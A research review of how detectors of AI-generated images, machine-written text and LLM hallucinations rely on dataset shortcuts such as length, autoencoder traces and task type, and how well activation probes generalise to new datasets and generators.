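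Changing the dataset hurt detection far more. A detector built on another language model, DeBERTa, scored between 0.50 and 0.61 when the questions and human answers came from the ELI5 dataset, whichever model wrote the machine answers. Baidya and colleagues call this a change of domain. However, ELI5 comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and so do 69% of the question pairs in HC3. Differences in subject or type of writer can hardly explain such a collapse, so the cause may be how the two datasets were prepared. Further evidence comes from a related test on ELI5, in which DeBERTa flagged every ChatGPT answer but no longer recognised human text, giving the human answers an average score of 0.85 for being machine-written.

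### More generators, and pairs of images

The simplest remedy is to train on more generators. As the table shows, adding GPT-image figures to Effort's training data raised its recall on them from 28.40% to 95.81%. Hu and colleagues point out that this result only measures performance on generators the detector has seen. Even on those generators, high recall is not guaranteed. After joint training, another detector, PatchFor, flagged 95% of GPT-image figures but only 12% of Nano Banana's.

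Joint training did not make the detectors robust to ordinary changes in the file, either. Effort's average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 71.6% when the test figures were saved with light JPEG compression (quality 95). The average covers three equal groups, one real and two generated, so a detector that flagged everything would score 66.7%. All the training images were PNG files, so the detectors could not use file format as a shortcut, but this also meant that Effort was not trained on compressed figures.

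Combining classifiers that make different mistakes can help detect text from new generators. Pudasaini and colleagues combined four types of classifier and tested them on a third collection, with text from GPT-3.5 and Claude. They report F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Among classifiers trained on PAN, the one that had done best on PAN had an average F1 of 64.0 on the third collection, while the combination had 94.6. For those trained on COLING, the corresponding scores were 78.6 and 87.1.

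A more ambitious remedy changes how researchers make the fake examples. Instead of collecting photographs from one place and generated images from another, they start with a photograph x and pass it through part of a generator to get a reconstruction F(x). The training set then consists of pairs:

(x, real) and (F(x), fake)

The two images in a pair show the same scene at the same size, and researchers can save them in the same format, so ideally the only difference is the generator's trace. In most of these systems, F is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds it. Many diffusion models work on the compressed version, so every image they produce passes through the rebuilding half.

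*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this method called B-Free, which uses a diffusion model to create several variants of each photograph. Some variants keep the content and others replace an object. A later method, DDA (dual data alignment), rebuilds each photograph with an autoencoder and also matches the frequencies of the original and the rebuilt image, meaning how much coarse and fine detail each contains.

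Detectors trained on such pairs do much better on unfamiliar data. *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared published detectors on 11 benchmarks. Six detectors without paired training averaged between 46% and 62%. Three with paired training averaged 70%, 75% and 91% (DDA).

Pairing probably doesn't account for all of this gain, because the detectors also use different pretrained image models. When Li, Yang and colleagues gave DDA a newer one, its average accuracy across 18 generators rose from 81.3% to 90.9% with no change in method. Pairing is also not the only approach that works. *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained on one generator without matched pairs. Its training images are blends of a photograph and a generated image,

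x_α = (1 − α)·x_real + α·x_generated

and it learns to estimate α, the share that is generated. Generated images are saved as JPEGs to match the photographs. This detector averaged 89.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 84.5% for DDA.

Other researchers try to keep detectors from learning shortcuts during training. In *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) observed that a detector's training error drops sharply within about 100 steps. They take this as a sign that it learns shortcuts first, and argue that more varied data cannot solve the problem because no dataset covers every future generator. The fast drop is weak evidence by itself, since it could also mean that real traces of image generation are easy to learn. Li, Yan and colleagues added learned noise to the detector's internal features, which improved average accuracy by up to 8 points over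 existing methods.

In *Out-of-Distribution AI-Generated Image Detection with Zero-Phase Deconvolution for Residual Whitening*, Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues (2026) extract the fine noise from each image and filter out the correlations between neighbouring pixels, which differ from one generator to another. This raised average accuracy on unseen generators by 12.6 points, although images from Adobe Firefly and Glide remained difficult to detect. They trained each classifier on only 1,200 images, so the gain may differ with more training data. The result suggests that a generator's most recognisable traces can hinder detection of other generators' images.

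### What survives the pairing

Pairing ensures that the difference between real and fake images comes from the reconstruction, so a detector can become very good at recognising that one kind of reconstruction. Li, Yang and colleagues call this artifact bias. With its original image model, DDA was 90.0% accurate on diffusion models, most of which use autoencoders similar to the one in its training, but only 72.5% accurate on GANs. Li, Yang and colleagues added a second set of fakes, made by shrinking each photograph and having a GAN restore it. They trained a separate detector on each set and combined the two, which raised accuracy to 92.2% on diffusion models and 89.8% on GANs. Training one detector on a mix of both sets gave weaker results, because a training step that improved detection of one kind of fake often did nothing for the other or made its detection worse.

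A more basic problem appears when only part of an image is fake. In inpainting, a user marks a region of a photograph and a model fills it with new content. If the model uses an autoencoder, it rebuilds the whole image, so pixels far from the marked region also change slightly. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested whether detectors respond to the new content or to these slight changes elsewhere. Let M be 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it. From the original photograph x and the inpainted image y, they made a third image:

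z = M·y + (1 − M)·x

Nebioglu and colleagues kept all of the generated content in each inpainted image and restored the original pixels everywhere else, a step they call inpainting exchange. They made 30,000 sets of original, inpainted and exchanged images and saved all three versions in the same way. A detector that recognised generated content should flag the exchanged images about as often as the inpainted ones.

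Most detectors lost much of their accuracy. Two commercial services, Hive and Sightengine, fell from over 90% to about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. DDA fell from 97.6% to 58.4% despite its paired training. B-Free fell less, from 97.4% to 81.1%, but it managed only 56% on the three-quarters of images in which the marked region covered at most a fifth of the picture. B-Free may have done better overall because some of its training variants keep the original background.

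One objection is that the exchange creates a kind of image, with a visible seam, that no detector has been trained on. Nebioglu and colleagues therefore varied the parts separately and reported how often a detector called Corvi2023 flagged each version.

| Image | Generated content? | Background rebuilt by an autoencoder? | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | No | No | 1% |
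| Photograph passed through an autoencoder, with no edit | No | Yes | 91% |
| Inpainted image with the real content put back in the marked region | No | Yes | 88% |
| Ordinary inpainted image | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Exchanged image | Yes | No | 11% |
| Image inpainted by a method that uses no autoencoder | Yes | No | 10% |

The detection rate depends almost entirely on whether an autoencoder rebuilt the background. A seam can't explain the result, since the last image in the table has no seam and still passes. The size of the marked region can't explain it either. When that region covered less than 5% of the image, the detection rate for ordinary inpainted images was close to its maximum, and 44 points higher than the rate for exchanged images with the same generated content.

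The generated content still contained some detectable evidence. When Nebioglu and colleagues showed Corvi2023 only the marked region, its accuracy was about 75% with or without the exchange. The detector made little use of this evidence when it could rely on an easier clue in the whole image. Training on exchanged images helped only partly. The best classifier they report reached 75.3% on such images, and a classifier trained on both exchanged and unexchanged images got 58.6% on images from an unfamiliar inpainting model.

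Whether the autoencoder's trace counts as a shortcut depends on what the user wants to know. The trace is good evidence that an image has been through an autoencoder, which may be all the user needs to know about an image generated from scratch. But a user who wants to know whether someone has changed what a photograph shows can't rely on it, because the detector flagged 91% of photographs in which nothing had been changed.

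### How far the comparison carries to falsehoods

A detector of fake images or machine-written text identifies an item's source, whereas a falsehood detector must separate true statements from false ones by the same generator. A model's true and false statements share its style, so a detector that recognises only that style cannot tell which statements are false.

A detector can learn to rely on writing style only if style correlates with the true and false labels in its dataset. Suppose a researcher takes 500 true sentences from an encyclopedia and has a model write 500 false ones. On this dataset, a classifier that recognises machine writing perfectly but cannot check facts would get 100% recall, no false positives and an AUROC of 1.0. If a company then runs it on 1,000 statements from the same model, 50 of them false, it will flag all 1,000. Recall and the false positive rate are then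 both 100%, and only 5% of the alarms are correct. Some fake-news detectors have a version of this fault and flag machine-written text even when it is true.

The link between a text's source and its truth can also be weaker. A dataset may contain true answers from a strong model and false ones from a weak model, or true passages in their original wording and false ones that a model has rewritten. Pooling generators with different error rates, which Rathmayr and colleagues warn about, creates the same kind of link.

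This difference in task limits what we can infer about falsehood detectors from the figures in this section. An image detector looks for the traces a generator leaves, and a new generator leaves different ones. But the claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is false whichever model makes it, and it contradicts the same documents. Effort's fall from 97.57% to 28.40% is therefore weak evidence that a falsehood detector will fail on a new model. Wang and colleagues' early success is equally weak evidence that one will work, because the generators they tested had a similar structure and may therefore have shared flaws.

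Progress in generators also affects the two tasks differently. Developers want generated images to look like photographs, so better models tend to leave fewer visible traces. A better language model may make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are still false, though they may be harder to recognise.

The methods for building and checking datasets carry over to falsehoods much better. A matched pair would be a true and a false version of the same passage, alike in length, layout and style. Such a pair can still mislead a detector, as the inpainting results show. A model that rewrites a passage to insert an error may also reword sentences that contain no error. A detector can then learn to recognise rewritten text, just as image detectors learned to recognise rebuilt backgrounds.

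Both of Nebioglu and colleagues' main controls have a direct equivalent in text. A researcher could have the same model rewrite true passages without changing any facts, then measure how many the detector flags. This corresponds to the photograph that passed through an autoencoder with no edit. The researcher could also restore the original wording of a passage with a planted error everywhere except in the false claim, which corresponds to the exchanged image. A detector that responds to falsity should rarely flag the rewritten true passages but still flag the restored false ones.

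Another option is to edit the source document instead of the response, as CH-Wang and colleagues did in the Elvis example. The response then contains no trace of editing, but the source document does, so a detector that reads both could still learn to recognise edited sources.

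## Do detectors respond to falsity or to clues that accompany it?

An early test of a detector on rewritten true text comes from fake-news research. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), Su, Zhuo and colleagues started with two collections of real and fake articles by human writers, GossipCop and PolitiFact. They gave ChatGPT the title and description of each fake article and had it write a new fake article. They then trained ten classifiers on human-written real news and on equal numbers of human-written and machine-written fakes, so every machine-written article in the training data was fake.

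On GossipCop, the classifiers caught 98% to almost 100% of the machine-written fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human-written ones. They also rejected many real articles after Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase them, which changed the wording and kept the facts. The larger version of the RoBERTa classifier accepted 81% of real articles in their original wording but 24% of the paraphrased ones, and the other nine classifiers accepted between 31% and 58% of the paraphrases. The higher catch rate for machine-written fakes could mean that ChatGPT writes less convincing ones, but that would not explain why the classifiers rejected paraphrases of real articles.

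The repair added machine-paraphrased real news to the training data. All ten classifiers then accepted at least 89% of the paraphrases as real. RoBERTa accepted 91%, and the share of human-written fakes it caught rose from 78% to 84%.

This is strong evidence of the original fault but weaker evidence that the repaired classifiers respond to falsity. ChatGPT wrote the true articles by paraphrasing complete texts and the fake ones from a title and a short description, so a classifier could still learn to tell the two procedures apart. The main before-and-after comparison also leaves out machine-written fakes, so it doesn't show how many the repaired classifiers still caught.

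Prompted judges can have this kind of bias too. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested whether four models would mistake real GossipCop articles for fake ones. Of these articles, 1,421 were celebrity and entertainment stories and 379 were hard news about subjects such as politics and crime. DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled 17.5% of the entertainment stories fake, compared with 7.4% of the hard news, and GPT-5.2 labeled 20.9% and 12.1% fake, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no clear gap.

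To test whether the articles' gossipy style led models to call them fake, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 entertainment stories as hard news while keeping their claims. DeepSeek called five of the stories fake before the rewrite and five after, while GPT-5.2's count rose from 11 to 16. Lai then read the two models' explanations for 85 wrong verdicts. Of these, 35 treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, and 27 treated entertainment journalism as an unreliable genre (six did both). The other 29 did neither.

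These results suggest that style is not the only cause, but the test was too small and noisy to rule it out as a partial cause. When Lai reran DeepSeek on the 249 entertainment stories it had called fake, with the same prompt and the randomness setting at zero, it changed its verdict on 94, so a few changed verdicts among 50 rewritten stories mean little. The rewriting also turned human prose into machine prose, which might have made some judges more likely to call a story fake and hidden a benefit from the new style. If the models do tend to call a whole genre fake, they are still responding to a clue that accompanies falsity, though that clue is not style.

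### Clues in hallucination datasets

HaluEval, a widely used test set for hallucination detectors, includes 35,000 false samples generated by ChatGPT, according to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026). *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that HaluEval's false answers tend to be longer than its true ones.

False answers also tend to be longer than faithful ones in PHANTOM, a dataset of questions about financial filings. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) compared 15,443 pairs of false and faithful answers to the same question. The false answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Three-quarters of the false answers had at least 55 words, while the median faithful answer had 25. Many faithful answers appear to be short extracts from the filing, so a detector trained on these pairs could do well by counting words.

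*PARALLAX* (2026) looked for clues of any kind in the wording, using a baseline that sees only the text of the answers, not a model's activations or probabilities. On four datasets that supply ready-made true and false answers, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.98, and its scores accounted for 81% of the variation in the scores of the detectors under test. On two datasets where models had answered freely, the baseline was at chance and accounted for only 8% of the variation. A probe's high score on the ready-made answers is therefore little evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording.

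Length is also a clue to errors that nobody planted. *The Illusion of Progress* had two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer ordinary trivia and search questions, and a judge model labelled the answers. Wrong answers were longer. The average length of ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. *HalluCXR* (2026) found a stronger effect in models that describe chest X-rays. A classifier given only response length scored 0.843, and adding the model's confidence, question type and one other feature raised this only to 0.858.

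So length helps predict where errors are likely, and someone screening X-ray reports might reasonably use it. But it stops working when the format changes. On narrow questions with short answers, it scored 0.449 in *HalluCXR*, slightly worse than guessing.

The method of labelling can also add a clue. Many earlier studies labelled an answer false if it shared too few words with a reference answer, measured by a score called ROUGE. A long correct answer gets a low ROUGE score because most of its words are not in the reference. In *The Illusion of Progress*, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE labels on Mistral's answers to one set of search questions. Under the judge's labels, which agreed with human raters far more often, the AUROC was 0.584. Repeating sentences within the answers added no information but raised the AUROC under ROUGE labels to 0.964.

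### The same model on a new dataset

A probe that detects falsity should still work on new questions put to the same model. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested this with several detectors that use a model's activations. They included ReDeEP, which estimates how much a model relies on supplied documents and how much on its own memory, and SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier.

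The first test used RAGTruth, in which models answer questions, summarise documents and turn structured records into prose. Annotators had found errors in 86% of Llama 2 7B's record-based responses, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every record-based response and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712. The detectors ReDeEP and SAPLMA scored 0.733 and 0.704. Within each task, ReDeEP scored only 0.636 on answers, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on record-based prose. The records are in a data format called JSON, and a probe on the model's activations ranked every prompt containing JSON above every prompt without it.

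Pooling tasks can thus inflate a score, just as pooling generators can. Some signal remained within individual tasks, where a simple linear probe scored between 0.64 and 0.69. But when Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the linear probe's score fell from 0.795 to 0.514, and the other detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The researchers attribute these results to cues specific to a task or dataset.

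The comparison with the simple rule supports that explanation well for the RAGTruth scores. It is less direct evidence of what caused the collapse on SQuAD, where a probe can also fail because it learned a narrow truth direction along with a general one, as Ying and colleagues argue.

Results on medical questions are similar. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes to four models' activations as each model began its answer, so the probes predict errors before the answer is finished. The questions came from two exam datasets, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, and from the automatically generated and expert-labelled parts of PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. The table gives AUROC for probes on a medical model, BioMistral, and a general one, Llama 3.1 8B.

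| Model | Probe trained on | MedMCQA | MedQA-USMLE | PubMedQA, automatic | PubMedQA, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | PubMedQA, automatic | 0.499 | 0.474 | 0.954 | 0.737 |
| BioMistral | MedMCQA | 0.722 | 0.614 | 0.632 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.1 | PubMedQA, automatic | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.974 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 | MedMCQA | 0.859 | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.630 |

The BioMistral probe that scored 0.954 on its own dataset did no better than guessing on either exam. It kept part of its accuracy on the other half of PubMedQA, where the questions are similar.

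The main AUROCs in the same work, 0.808 for BioMistral and 0.863 for Llama, come from all four datasets together. But BioMistral got 61% of MedMCQA questions wrong and only 4.5% of the automatic PubMedQA questions. Based on the published counts, a detector that scored each question by its dataset's error rate alone would have an AUROC of about 0.72 for BioMistral and 0.67 for Llama. BioMistral's probe therefore adds fairly little to knowing which dataset a question came from. Llama's adds more, and its MedMCQA probe also transfers better, which suggests that the failure varies by model.

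Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers are enough to predict its hallucinations. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether such neurons, selected in one domain, also predict hallucinations in others. They selected neurons separately for general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers using these neurons averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in the domain where the neurons were selected and 0.563 in the others.

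Transfer between law and science was better, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects need structured logical reasoning, but both datasets also consist of multiple-choice questions, so the shared format may be the reason.

Some transfers were far below chance. A classifier trained on one model's answers to code questions scored 0.210 on moral questions, which the authors interpret as a sign of opposed mechanisms. A simpler explanation may be that both tasks call for one of two answers, and the classifier learned that the model tends to be wrong when it answers "yes". If the model tends to be wrong when it answers "no" in the second dataset, the ranking reverses. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 questions.

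Vaddi and Vaddi also switched the selected neurons off. This changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The neurons seem to indicate errors without doing much to cause them.

### Looking for wavering

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, accept that ordinary probes transfer badly and propose using them differently. Their method, SpikeScore, keeps the conversation going after the model's first answer. A series of follow-up prompts extends it to 20 turns, and SAPLMA scores the model's answer at each turn. If S(k) is the score at turn k, SpikeScore is the largest value of

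|S(k+1) − 2·S(k) + S(k−1)|

over the whole conversation. This expression is large when the score jumps and falls back. Scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 give |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.2, while 0.70, 0.72 and 0.73 give 0.01. The idea is that a model that began with a false answer is more likely to contradict itself when questioned further.

The formula also suggests why the method might still work on a different dataset. If unfamiliar questions raise every SAPLMA score by 0.2, a fixed threshold on the scores will fail, but SpikeScore will stay the same because the added amounts cancel in the formula.

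Deng and colleagues trained SAPLMA on each of six datasets in turn and tested on the other five. Averaged over these tests, SAPLMA alone had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.58 on the four models they studied, and SpikeScore had 0.75 to 0.79. On one of the models, though, SpikeScore was only 0.001 ahead of ICR Probe, another detector meant for use across datasets. After training on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, SpikeScore had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.85 on RAGTruth, where answers are based on retrieved documents, compared with 0.59 to 0.63 for SAPLMA.

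This is a substantial gain, and it shows that a probe with near-chance scores on a new dataset can still contain useful information. It is weaker evidence for a signal of falsity itself, because SpikeScore measures instability, and a model that has thoroughly learned a common misconception may repeat it consistently for 20 turns. The version that replaces SAPLMA with perplexity, which needs no training, still reached 0.67 to 0.72, so much of the performance comes from the extended conversation. That conversation also makes the method computationally intensive and requires access to the generator for further questions.

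Deng and colleagues also prove that a false answer will outscore a true one with a probability of at least 0.775. The proof assumes limits on the average and spread of SpikeScore that they measured on the same six datasets, so the guarantee may not hold on other data.

### Error rates learned from the training set

A detector can fail on a new dataset even if it relies on no misleading clue, because it also learns how common errors were in its training data. Consider a well-calibrated classifier that judges whole responses. In effect, it multiplies two numbers:

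odds of false = (odds of false in the training data) × (how much likelier the evidence is if the response is false)

If 96% of the training responses contained an error, the classifier starts with odds of 24 to 1 that a response is false. Evidence that is four times as likely in a correct response as in a false one lowers those odds to 6 to 1, which is still an 86% chance that the response is false. If only 10% of the training responses had contained an error, the same evidence would have put that chance at about 3%.

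Huang and Lane (2026) observed this kind of carry-over in *SHAM-Bench*, a benchmark of 6,461 responses from six datasets in which people had marked the unsupported words. A detector trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of examples contain a hallucination, marked too much text in datasets with few errors. A detector trained on RAGTruth, whose summaries contain few unsupported words, marked too little text in datasets with many errors. Each detector predicted a distribution of error rates similar to the one in its training data, regardless of the test data.

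The F1 scores moved in the same direction. The RAGTruth detector scored 0.835 on summaries from its own dataset but 0.323 and 0.357 on two other sets of summaries. The PsiloQA detector scored 0.556 on a question-answering set with many errors and 0.072 on one with few.

These drops are harder to interpret than the predicted error rates, because F1 depends on how common errors are. The same detector, with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, has an F1 of 0.82 if 40% of the words are unsupported and 0.38 if 4% are.

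Huang and Lane prompted GPT-5-mini to find unsupported text and allowed it to reason first. Its F1 varied less across the six tasks, ranging from 0.40 to 0.60, while the RAGTruth detector's ranged from 0.35 to 0.87. The RAGTruth detector still had a slightly higher average (0.518 versus 0.498), partly because about 41% of the benchmark comes from RAGTruth.

A detector with the wrong error rate in a new setting is easier to fix than one that relies on a shortcut. If the detector still ranks statements correctly, a small labelled sample from that setting is enough to choose a better threshold. Changing the threshold won't help if the ranking depended on a clue that has disappeared.

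### Checks that expose a shortcut

The easiest check is to give a simple classifier only the suspected clue, such as the number of words or the type of task, and compare its score with the detector's. A close match suggests that the detector may use the clue but doesn't prove it, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways. The next step is to hold the clue constant, as Dubanowska and colleagues did for ReDeEP by scoring each task separately.

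Researchers can test whether a detector relies on response length by sorting responses into length bands and computing the AUROC within each. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports this for a detector that uses a model's internal signals. Its AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four bands, so length explains little of its success. The AUROC fell to 0.865 among the longest tenth of responses, but there were only 31 of these.

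Another option is a partial correlation. Let s be the detector's score, L the length of the answer and y the label, with 1 for false. The correlation between score and length that remains after allowing for the label is

r(s, L given y) = [r(s,L) − r(s,y)·r(L,y)] / √[(1 − r(s,y)²)(1 − r(L,y)²)]

Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and length has a correlation of 0.3 with it. If score and length were related only through the label, we would expect a correlation of 0.15 between them (0.5 × 0.3), and the formula would give 0. *The First Token Knows* (2026) applied this test to a measure of a model's confidence at the start of its answer. For Llama, the correlation with length shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 on one set of questions, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another, where some dependence on length remained.

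Another check is to remove information the detector is supposed to use. If a detector is meant to compare a response with a document, its performance should drop sharply without the document. Removing the question similarly tests whether the detector uses it. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the evidence from HaluEval and tested a DeBERTa-based classifier. On summaries, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73. Flagging every summary would give 0.67 if half were false, so the classifier had relied heavily on the source text. On question answering, F1 fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

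The paper that describes that test suggests that false answers in HaluEval often contain implausible names or numbers, which the classifier can recognise without the passage. That may be right, since a language model has some knowledge of its own. But HaluEval's false answers also tend to be longer than its true ones, and hiding the passage can't show whether the classifier is using knowledge or length, so the test has to be combined with a length-only baseline.

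Rewriting true items in the style of the false ones is the most direct check, and it exposed the bias in Su and colleagues' classifiers. The same model should rewrite both true and false items by the same procedure, and someone should confirm that the rewriting preserved the facts. Lai's reruns show that researchers using a prompted judge also need to know how many of its verdicts change when it is rerun on unchanged items.

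Dubanowska and colleagues also recommend having detectors mark the wrong part of an answer. A detector that relies on length or task type cannot pick out one incorrect date. On SHAM-Bench, GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 passages that people had marked. A detector that marked every word would overlap with all of them, so this check is informative only if researchers also count how much supported text the detector marks.

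## Do detectors that read finished text work on unseen models?

A detector that works well on one dataset can do no better than chance on another, even when the same model writes all the answers. Switching to a new generator hurt performance much less in the two most careful tests of detectors that read finished text, both of which used observers. Stronger generators' errors still tend to be harder to catch, even for a detector trained on their output.

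### Five models reading one another's answers

To train their probes, Obeso and colleagues needed labels for individual names, dates and citations in long answers. They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and added about ten times as many new ones, including requests for biographies, research overviews with references and the background of landmark American court cases. Every request asked for as many specific details as possible, to give a model many chances to invent something. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each detail in the answers and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted every detail without a "Supported" label as hallucinated.

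The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B. For the cross-model test, each was given the type of probe that also makes small adjustments to the model, trained only on that model's own labelled answers. Each probe was then tested on the other four models' answers to 2,000 prompts absent from the training data. Its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's answers. The source of the training text also mattered little. A probe on Mistral scored within 0.02 of its usual result when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers instead of Mistral's.

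Probes on larger models did better on text from every generator, though they also had more adjustable parameters. All the probes did worse on text from larger generators. Obeso and colleagues suggest that this text includes correct facts that a smaller reading model never learned. If the 70-billion-parameter Llama correctly names the author of an obscure paper, an 8-billion-parameter reader may be unable to tell that name from an invented one. This explanation fits the shared-signal view, which predicts that the loss will be small only where the reading model has learned the relevant facts. The drop is also a practical concern, since users usually want a detector that takes less compute to run than the model it checks.

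The same paper reports a recall of about 70% at a 10% false positive rate, but for other probes. The main probes on the two Llama models were trained on about 25,000 examples from all five models' answers, so none of those models was new to them. On LongFact, they caught 68% of the hallucinated details in Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 72% in Llama 3.3 70B's. The probes on Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, each trained on 2,000 answers from its own model, caught 62% to 68%.

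Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production. In one test, they made Llama 3.3 70B stop answering short factual questions whenever its probe's score passed 0.5. The accuracy of its attempted answers rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. But it attempted only 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 21% to about 10%.

The labels could also make transfer look better than it is. One Claude model labelled the training and test answers of all five generators, and it was instructed to be "skeptical and cautious about highly specific or obscure claims". It was supposed to label any claim it could not confirm "Insufficient Information", which counted as a hallucination. In an audit, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in 100 passages reworded from Wikipedia. The labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly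 flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

If those wrong labels fall mainly on obscure details, a probe can learn to flag obscurity. The test labels contain the same mistake, so the probe's false alarms on another model's text count as correct. If the wrong labels fall at random, they lower the scores on every generator, and the probes are more accurate than their scores indicate. The audit doesn't show where the wrong labels fall. Relabeling 224 of the test answers with Claude Opus 4 changed the AUROCs by only about 0.01, but a second Claude model may well make the same labeling mistakes as the first.

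Shared labels should affect a probe's scores on its own model's text about as much as its scores on other models' text, so they don't easily explain why the gap is so small. But with these labels, it's unclear whether the probes detect fabrication in other models' text or details that a web search is unlikely to confirm. The Llama probes scored about 0.88 on mathematics problems, where the label depended only on the final answer, which favours fabrication. However, each probe in that test read only its own model's solutions. A cross-model test with labels from people or an answer key would be much stronger evidence.

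### Checking a response against its documents

An observer's limited knowledge matters less if the user has supplied a document that settles the question. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) describes an early probe of this kind, which used Gemma 2 9B as the observer to classify whether a document's last sentence was supported by the text before it. The probe lost little accuracy from one news dataset to another. On a million passages of general text, it gave its lowest scores to repeated content, so it may partly measure how much a sentence repeats earlier text.

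Rathmayr and colleagues tested their observer probe, the Grounding Probe, on more generators. It averages activations over the response tokens only, because the tokens of the passages and question are the same for faithful and unfaithful responses. It then processes the average, h, in three steps:

1. It rescales each entry using that entry's mean μ and standard deviation σ in the training data, h̃ = (h − μ)/σ, so that entries with large values do not dominate.
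2. It reduces the list to 512 numbers, x = Wᵀh̃, where the columns of W are the 512 directions in which the training data vary most.
3. It applies the usual probe formula, p = sigmoid(w·x + b).

The second step keeps the probe from memorising its training data, 15,090 human-labelled RAGTruth responses. Without this step, a probe on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training responses but 0.801 on new ones. The step raised the score on new responses to 0.894. A stronger penalty on large weights worked just as well, so the gain comes from limiting the probe's flexibility rather than from this particular method.

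Across four observers, the probes scored 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 test responses. Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.924 by averaging the best probe's score with that of LettuceDetect, a classifier trained to mark unsupported words. When they asked the same four observers whether a response contained anything unsupported, the answers scored only 0.418 to 0.728. They tried just one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

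### Leaving one generator out

RAGTruth's training data contain responses from all six of the generators in its test data, so those scores don't measure performance on an unseen model. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore retrained the probes, leaving out one generator at a time. They first compared two probes trained on equal numbers of responses, one with some of the target generator's responses and one without, and tested both on the rest of that generator's responses. On average, the probe trained without the target generator's responses scored 0.002 to 0.004 higher, depending on the observer. For individual generators, the difference ranged from 0.012 lower to 0.027 higher.

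This comparison is flawed because the training and test data share source material. All six models responded to each of RAGTruth's 2,514 sets of source material, so when GPT-4 is left out of training, the probe still trains on the other five models' responses to the documents in the GPT-4 test. If most models misreport a confusing date in one document, the probe could learn that responses to that document are usually wrong and flag GPT-4's response without checking it against the document. When the researchers also removed the shared source material, the probe that had not seen the generator scored 0.003 lower on average. The differences for individual generators ranged from 0.018 lower to 0.013 higher.

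Because the training sets are kept equal in size, removing one generator's responses also changes how many come from the others. To measure this effect alone, Rathmayr and colleagues kept the target generator in and changed only the number of other responses, which changed the score by 0.001. They conclude that leaving a generator out lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02, but do not claim that it has no effect.

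All six generators date from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Removing one Llama 2 model therefore leaves two similar models in the training data. The bound is good evidence about one more model of the same generation, but much weaker evidence about a model from 2026. It also applies only when the same observer reads the new text. In a pilot study for CHORD, Deng and colleagues moved detectors' weights directly between three models, and the scores fell close to chance.

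Response length explains little of the Grounding Probe's success on RAGTruth. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664. But when Rathmayr and colleagues divided the responses into ten bands by length and compared them only within each band, the best probe's AUROC fell just slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

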